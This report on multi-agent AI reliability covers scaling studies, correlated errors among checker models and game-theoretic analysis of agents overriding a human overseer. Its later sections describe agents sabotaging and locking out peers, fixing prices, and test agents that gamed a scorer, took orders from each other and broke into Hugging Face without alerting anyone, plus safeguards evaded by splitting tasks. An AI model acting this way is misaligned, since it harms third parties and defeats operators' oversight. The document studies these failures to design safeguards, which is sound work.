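Researchers can tell whether teams do better than single agents only if both have the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same across 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. They used six task sets and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table gives averages over all the tasks.

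| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent copies | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator with contact between peers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column gives an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent copies got 17 times as many tasks wrong. The third column, calculated from the completion rates, shows that they failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and that the other teams failed about as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their independent copies were also at a disadvantage, because the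 system joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator completed 63.1% of tasks and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One subagent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the agent that did the crafting had instant access to both.

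Teams also made different mistakes from single agents. Teams with an orchestrator left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But teams had coordination failures that a single agent can't have, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% when the subagents could also contact each other.

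Kim and colleagues found that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent completed more than about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust result, but the threshold may differ for an airline's agents. The AI models they tested are now about a year old, the main experiments used teams of up to four agents, and the best statistical model of the results explained only about 41% of the variation in new cases. The reason for the threshold is more general than the 45% figure. A better single agent leaves fewer errors for a team to correct, while coordination still adds overhead.

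That overhead grows quickly with team size. In the same experiments, the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, so under a fixed budget, agents in teams larger than three or four had little left for their own work. By contrast, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

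Much larger teams can succeed on suitable tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this took 30 hours. A team of dozens had needed 11 days for the first version, but it used an older model, so the speedup can't be attributed to team size alone. A formal proof suits a large team because it divides into many smaller results and software can check each one, which lets agents build on each other's results without having to trust each other.

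### Experiments with larger teams

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) covers teams whose work is harder to check. It tested how well agents work together on a common task, and also includes experiments in which agents with competing aims fought over a server, fixed prices and flooded a job queue.

In the first experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

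The team therefore found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, while the independent agents found 3.2. But roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in cost per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. An operator who wants to find as many flaws as possible would have reason to use both methods.

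In that search, an agent that missed a flaw did no damage to the others' work. In Anthropic's second experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents built a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, which made them more dependent on each other. Some teams got no roles, some got a list of sub-teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

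The models did differ in how they combined their work. In teams of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 often worked on other agents' files and still got most of its changes accepted. A high acceptance rate can mean either that agents coordinate well or that they avoid working together.

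### Listening to the right teammate

A team can have all the facts it needs and still make the wrong decision. Suppose four agents discuss a large refund. All of them know that the airline cancelled the flight and that the customer has asked for cash. Only one knows that the customer has already received the money through a travel agency. If that agent doesn't mention the payment, or the others don't give it enough weight, the team refunds the customer a second time.

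Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy. Facts known to all the agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

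An agent can also trust a teammate too much. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that this might happen. The reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle identify the liar from contradictions between them. As the rate of lying increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

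Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help against the liar but make it harder for a lone agent with the decisive fact to persuade the group. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a better model can improve both abilities. Adding "be more sceptical" to the refund team's prompt is riskier, so the airline should run both tests before and after adding it.

### Why adding checkers disappoints

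The airline might hope to avoid such problems by having three agents check each payment and following the majority. Suppose each checker is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose half of each checker's errors come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous clause in the policy, which misleads all three in 2.5% of cases. In the other 97.5%, each checker errs independently with a probability of about 2.6%, which keeps its overall error rate at 5%. Two or more of them then err together in about 0.19% of those cases, so the majority is wrong with a probability of

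0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0019 ≈ 2.7%

Voting removes about 85% of the errors when the checkers fail independently, but less than half when they share a cause. More checkers of the same kind can't bring the error rate below 2.5%, because the ambiguous clause would mislead them too. When several agents or checks fail on the same case because of a shared cause, this is called correlated failure. It also makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. Three independent checkers would all be wrong in 1 case in 8,000, but these three are all wrong in about 1 in 40.

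Software engineers knew long before language models that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. In a million random tests, 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together.

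Knight and Leveson had suspected that people who work separately still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Language models may have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If an airline replaced its checkers with more accurate ones, the remaining errors might therefore overlap more.

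Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of this gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

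These items were often ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected. Checkers that apply a precise fare rule could be more independent, so the airline can't assume that its own panel is worth two votes either.

A system could instead try to pick the best of several models' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and showed that the share of tasks on which every model fails limits how well this can work. If all of them fail on 3% of tasks, even a perfect selector succeeds on at most 97%. Estimates of this share based on the correlation between pairs of models are 2.5 to 8.3 times too low on open-ended tasks, so an operator has to count the tasks that every model gets wrong.

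For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the chance that both accept the same false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In one of their experiments, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.36 in pairs from the same family and 0.26 in pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly. The pairs differed so much in accuracy that the choice of family hardly mattered.

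Variety among checkers can still help the airline. If two checkers each accept 5% of wrong payments, the formula predicts that both will accept 2.0% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 1.5% at 0.26. With error rates this low, most joint failures come from the correlation. The airline should first look for accurate checkers, then choose from those the ones that fail on different cases.

### Requirements for a team

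The airline can turn these findings into five requirements. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Typed handovers | Every message about a payment has separate fields for the booking, amount, currency, evidence and unfinished checks. Software rejects incomplete messages. | Remove or corrupt one field at a time. |
| One owner per resource | Only one agent at a time can change a booking or pay a claim. | Have two agents attempt the same refund at once. |
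| Varied checkers | At most 1 in 1,000 wrong payments gets past all the checks. | Plant wrong payments and count those that every checker accepts. |
| Protection for dissent | An objection that cites evidence holds up the payment until someone has checked that evidence. | Give the decisive fact to one agent. In other runs, give one agent a false fact. |
| Equal-cost comparison | The team settles more claims correctly than a single agent with the same budget, and has no more serious failures. | Run both on the same claims. |

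A typed handover prevents a payment agent from reading 240 dollars as 240 euros. It can't guarantee that the amount is right, so the evidence field should point to the booking record, which the next agent can open. The format errors in *MASLab* suggest that a strict format can also stop a team from finishing. The scaffold should fill in fields such as the booking number from the database, and give the reason when it rejects an agent's message. If the agent fails again, the case should go to staff.

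The bookings system should enforce ownership, since an agent may ignore an instruction to leave a booking alone. If the owner stops halfway through a refund, the next owner needs a record of the steps already completed. Exclusive ownership limits how much work agents can share, but this matters little for refunds because two agents rarely need to edit the same booking.

Checkers can differ in more than their model. One could be ordinary software that recalculates the amount from the fare rules. Another could be a model that sees the customer's letter but not the first agent's reasoning, which might persuade it. Staff could review a random sample. Planting errors then shows whether the checkers still miss the same ones. If three checkers each miss 5% of 1,000 wrong payments independently, together they will probably catch every one, since the expected number missed by all three is only 0.125.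 If half of each checker's misses have a cause common to all three, about 25 payments will get past all of them.

The airline can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking models about pairs of opposite statements, as Gorbett and colleagues did. In the refund case, it could separately ask two checkers whether the customer has flown the outbound leg and whether the customer has not. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they share an error. This method detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the data. It can't detect the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

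The scaffold can protect a dissenting agent by having each agent record its view before it reads the others'. The agent that knows about the travel agent's payment will then report it before a consensus forms. The rule depends on evidence because a faulty agent could otherwise block every payment by objecting. Someone can check a payment record in seconds, whereas a vote would favour the three agents that have never seen it.

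The comparison with a single agent should include everything the team spends on messages, checks and repeated work. It should also let the single agent use the same budget in whatever way works best, such as calculating an amount several times. The results in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* suggest that the airline would gain little by splitting one refund among specialist agents, because most steps depend on earlier ones. The 2,000 storm claims are a better case for a team, since agents can work on separate claims at the same time.

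## Agents with different goals in a shared environment

The agents in the refund team all had the same job. An airline also runs agents with different jobs, and it may receive messages from agents that work for passengers or other companies. Each of these agents can meet its own requirement while the group fails.

Suppose the airline sets aside 100,000 euros for passengers stranded by the storm. Three purchasing agents share this budget. One books hotels, one buys meals and one hires coaches, and each may spend up to 40% of the budget. If each spends 40,000 euros, all three have kept to their limits but the airline has overspent by 20,000 euros. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem.

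Limiting each agent to 33% would prevent the overspending, but the hotel agent might then run out of money while the coach agent had plenty left. A limit on the shared balance would be better. The payment system would reserve money before an agent committed to a purchase, and refuse any reservation that took the total above 100,000 euros. Telling the agents to check the balance first is not enough, because all three could check at the same moment and each conclude that it could afford its purchase.

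Sometimes no agent can prevent the harm by itself. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses a hypothetical example of three factories on three lakes, where each factory has to dump its waste into one of two lakes. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die, and the third can't prevent this wherever it dumps its own waste. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, as Leveson does, that people should judge effects at the level of the whole system.

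### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

The same problem affects human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. The agent doesn't know the action's value to that person, *u*. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth

E[max(*u*, 0)]

This is never less than E[*u*], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do harm therefore has a reason to wait.

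Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether this still holds when there are two agents. They assume that the person sometimes makes mistakes, and more often when a parameter *β* is larger. If an agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the agent prefers to wait when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and their joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. The table lists agent 1's expected value first, then agent 2's.

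| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Agent 1 still prefers acting (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18). The only stable outcome is that both agents override the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

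Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether the first agent acts or waits, so it doesn't affect the first agent's choice. Refunds to two different passengers roughly fit this description, but two attempts to use the last seat on a flight do not. The result can fail even if the combined value differs only slightly from the sum.

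The main analysis covers two agents and one human overseer. The agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. The result proves that such a failure can happen, but it doesn't indicate how often AI models would behave this way. In the example, agent 1 gains only 0.02 by no longer waiting.

Communication could help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait, so a credible promise to wait would solve the problem. It would not solve the advertising example, where agent 1 gains by acting even if agent 2 waits.

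An operator's most important assumption is that each agent can act without approval. If an airline's payment system releases money only after a manager approves it, an agent must wait, even if paying sooner would serve its goal.

Safeguards against misuse can also fail when work is split among several agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards by dividing a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents, so checks on each task missed the campaign's overall purpose.

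### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as between competing sellers. The examples in the table are invented.

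| Failure | Example | Possible cure | Risk of the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two agents rebook the same passenger on different flights | Let the agents send each other messages | Agents that should compete can agree on prices |
| Conflict | One agent keeps releasing a seat that another keeps reserving | Train agents to give way to each other | An agent abandons its principal's instructions because others ask it to |
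| Collusion | Rival airlines' pricing agents keep fares high | Block messages and train agents to resist outside influence | Agents can't settle disputes, or treat every other agent as an enemy |

Anderson recounts that in a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to a side effect of training meant to help its models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training responsible out of Claude Opus 4.8.

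Aligning every agent with its own principal would not prevent conflict because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, the principals may want different things. For example, a passenger's assistant could faithfully seek the largest possible refund while the airline's agent faithfully applied the airline's policy. Both agents would be reliable, but they could exchange messages for hours unless someone had set a rule for ending the dispute.

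### Conflict, pricing and queues in experiments

In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on one shared machine, so only one copy could succeed. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

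With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own programs and locked each other out. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic defined as a resolution that all three agents accepted. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

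The 98% includes some runs in which a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access, so it doesn't measure good behaviour throughout a run. A truce could also leave users with an outcome they hadn't chosen. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. One agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losers then gave up the task their users had set, although no user had agreed to the contest.

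In another experiment, three to eight agents acted as sellers in a market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

An operator that tests pricing agents for collusion should measure how far their prices stay above cost, because matching prices are not enough to establish it. Fierce competition would also push sellers towards the same price, close to the wholesale cost. The experiment still suggests that blocking private messages won't keep agents independent if they can watch each other's public actions.

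In a third experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that retried up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about 1 in 20,500. Retrying is sensible for a single agent, but it blocks the queue when every agent does it. Copies of a model are especially likely to do the same thing at once, for the same reasons that their errors are correlated.

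As one possible remedy, Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue. In the pricing experiment, however, the sellers used a shared channel to fix their prices. Whether agents should be able to talk to each other therefore depends on the task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident.

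The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. It unintentionally gave many of them tasks that were impossible by the permitted route. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

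Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages on an internal service they all used. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined the exchange and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI's automated scorer did not read their transcripts, so they could have received full marks by submitting those answers. But they believed the scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

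Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
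| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although one dropped a plan to email the owner of a dataset after another agent vetoed it. The researchers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

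The agents also made rules for working together, which let them claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules sometimes worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead with a risky proposal. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The signatures could show which agent had sent an order, although no agent had the authority to give orders.

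Some agents gave up their own tasks for the group by running experiments that were likely to end their runs, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to. OpenAI believes that training its models to cooperate through an official tool made them more likely to cooperate through unofficial channels too. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents that used those channels.

### Reduced safeguards and missed warnings

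OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without several of its product safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous cyber activity, a system prompt instructing agents to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and prompt could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold.

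OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to another ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that someone had gained administrator access to the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents set up a new message board the next day.

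The managers responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The table matches each stage with the kind of requirement it breached.

| Stage | Requirement breached |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set tasks with no permitted solution | Every task has a permitted solution, or the agent can report that there is none |
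| Agents exchanged messages | Agents work alone |
| Agents tried to fool the scorer | Agents pursue the intended goal and don't cheat |
| Agents took assignments from each other | Agents accept orders only from those with authority to give them |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Agents use only the systems they have permission to use |
| No agent alerted a person | Agents report serious breaches |
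| OpenAI let the tests continue or resume | The operator stops a run until it understands an unexplained breach |

### What the incident can show about ordinary use

The case is strong evidence that many agents can organise themselves without permission and do real damage, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some had budgets large enough to run for days, and participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. A refund agent limited to 30 tool calls would have far less opportunity to do the same.

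The case also cannot show how much the agents influenced each other. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board when the attack grew joined in, but most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson suggests that they may have used the other agents' behavior to justify what they were already inclined to do.

The evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently all in small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern was outside its scope. At least one similar case has occurred at another developer. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had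 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose, as an illustration, that safeguards lower the chance of an agent starting such a project from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one starts is still

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

One agent starting a project may be enough for it to spread, if other agents can find the project and are willing to join. The operator therefore has to limit how behaviour spreads as well as how often it starts.

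### Requirements for the shared bookings database

The refund agent's original requirement assumed that no other agent changes the bookings. Once the airline adds a rebooking agent and a sales agent to the same database, that assumption is false, and the earlier test results may not apply.

The new requirement should state which agents the refund agent may deal with and what each may ask of it. The scaffold should verify who sent each message, as with a manager's instructions. A passenger's own assistant might have permission to withdraw that passenger's claim, but not to ask about other passengers' claims. Agents should not gain authority by agreeing with one another, because a group could then approve an action that none of its members is allowed to take.

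People can also give conflicting orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have claims on its behaviour, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. If the refunds manager wants empty seats released at once and the rebooking manager wants them held for stranded passengers, the airline has to decide which instruction has priority, rather than leave the two agents to compete or negotiate over the seats.

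Some conflicts will appear only once the agents are running. When the refund agent finds that another agent keeps reversing its changes, it should stop changing that booking and record what it was trying to do. It must not undo the other agent's work again, hide its own actions or remove the other agent's access. The database can enforce most of this by giving neither agent the power to change the other's permissions. The airline also needs a safe default while the dispute lasts, such as holding the seat for 30 minutes, so the passenger doesn't lose it.

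The agent should refer a case to a person if

- two valid instructions conflict;
- it can't finish the task by permitted means;
- another agent asks it to exceed its authority; or
- it sees another agent causing serious harm.

For reporting to work, the agent needs a reporting tool, an instruction that reporting is part of its job, and scoring that doesn't penalize it for admitting that a task is impossible. Someone also has to respond to its reports. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

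A shared resource needs a limit on total use as well as a limit for each agent. For example, if the database can handle 100 requests a second, the airline could reserve 40 for its staff and allow each of its three agents 20. An agent whose request fails should wait longer before each new attempt. As with ownership of bookings, the database should enforce these limits.

Finally, testers have to run the agents together. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers test AI systems in isolation. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of tests with several agents in the reports that developers publish about their models. The airline could start with five tests:

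1. Run each agent alone, then all of them on the same cases, and compare the results.
2. Give two agents incompatible instructions about one booking.
3. Have another agent claim false authority, or invite the refund agent to join others in breaking a rule.
4. Leave a message from an unknown agent where the refund agent should be working alone, and check whether it reports it.
5. Increase the number of copies until the database is overloaded.

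Testers should count harm to the whole system, such as seats sold twice or spending over budget, as well as each agent's breaches. They should also include cases where agents should cooperate, because an agent that ignored all others would pass the third test but be useless for rebooking a family.

The airline can't test every combination of agents. Six kinds of agent form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, before counting different models, instructions or numbers of copies. It also can't know in advance which assistants its passengers will use. The limits on money, access and request rates therefore have to hold for any combination of agents.

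## Measuring reliability and how much testing a claim needs

The airline has tests for the refund agent's goal, plans, adaptation and dealings with other agents, but it still has to work out how often the agent fails and how far to trust that figure. Suppose the agent handles 50 refunds in a demonstration without a mistake. An agent that failed on 5.8% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 50 correctly, and in service it would fail more than 2,300 customers a month.

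### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
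| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same comparison when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same comparison when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
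| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs that break no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.6², or 0.36. One that succeeds in all five scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, lists one agent with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2%, and both score 0.84 for outcome consistency.

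The formula corrects an earlier version that gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, according to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton research team's online dashboard. Under that version, an agent that succeeded four times in five looked no more consistent than one that succeeded half the time. Four readers noticed the mistake independently.

The two metrics for actions can differ widely. Suppose the refund agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the booking, calculates the refund and pays it. In a second run it swaps the first two steps. The mix of actions scores 1 because it is identical in both runs, but the order scores 0.5 because two of the four positions differ.

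Each robustness metric is a ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

If the agent settles 80% of claims correctly, and 72% after testers reword them, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.90. This ratio doesn't measure how accurate the agent was on the original wording. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows a robustness of 0.98 for a model that completed only 20.5% of its airline tasks.

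For predictability, the agent states its confidence *c* after each task. With *y* equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the Brier score used here is

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Suppose the agent is 90% confident about each of ten refunds and gets seven right. Each correct refund contributes 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong one 0.9², or 0.81. The average is 0.25, so the agent scores 0.75. If it had been 95% confident about the seven correct refunds and 30% confident about the three wrong ones, it would have scored 0.97, and staff would have known which refunds to check.

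The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page reports a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400 on airline tasks. The violation rate is therefore 0.064, or about one run in 16, and the average severity is 0.6. This gives a safety score of 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962, which sounds high given how often the model broke a rule.

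### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate does not show how failures are spread across tasks, but two other measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. The table compares two agents that both succeed in 90% of runs.

| Agent | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 |
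| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Almost 1 | 0.9⁸, or 0.43 |

Pass@k suits work where someone can choose the best attempt, as when a programmer asks for eight versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. The refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so pass^k is a better guide to whether customers with the same claim will get the same answer. If each task is equally common, each agent mishandles 4,000 of the airline's 40,000 monthly requests, even if their pass^k scores differ.

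To estimate pass^k for a task, testers calculate the fraction of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, both runs succeeded in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Estimating pass^8 this way requires at least eight runs per task.

The company Sierra introduced τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in 2024 partly to measure reliability. Agents based on GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks, and about 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. If they had had a 50% chance of completing each task on every attempt, they would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 0.4% of tasks, so they must have completed some tasks dependably and others hardly ever.

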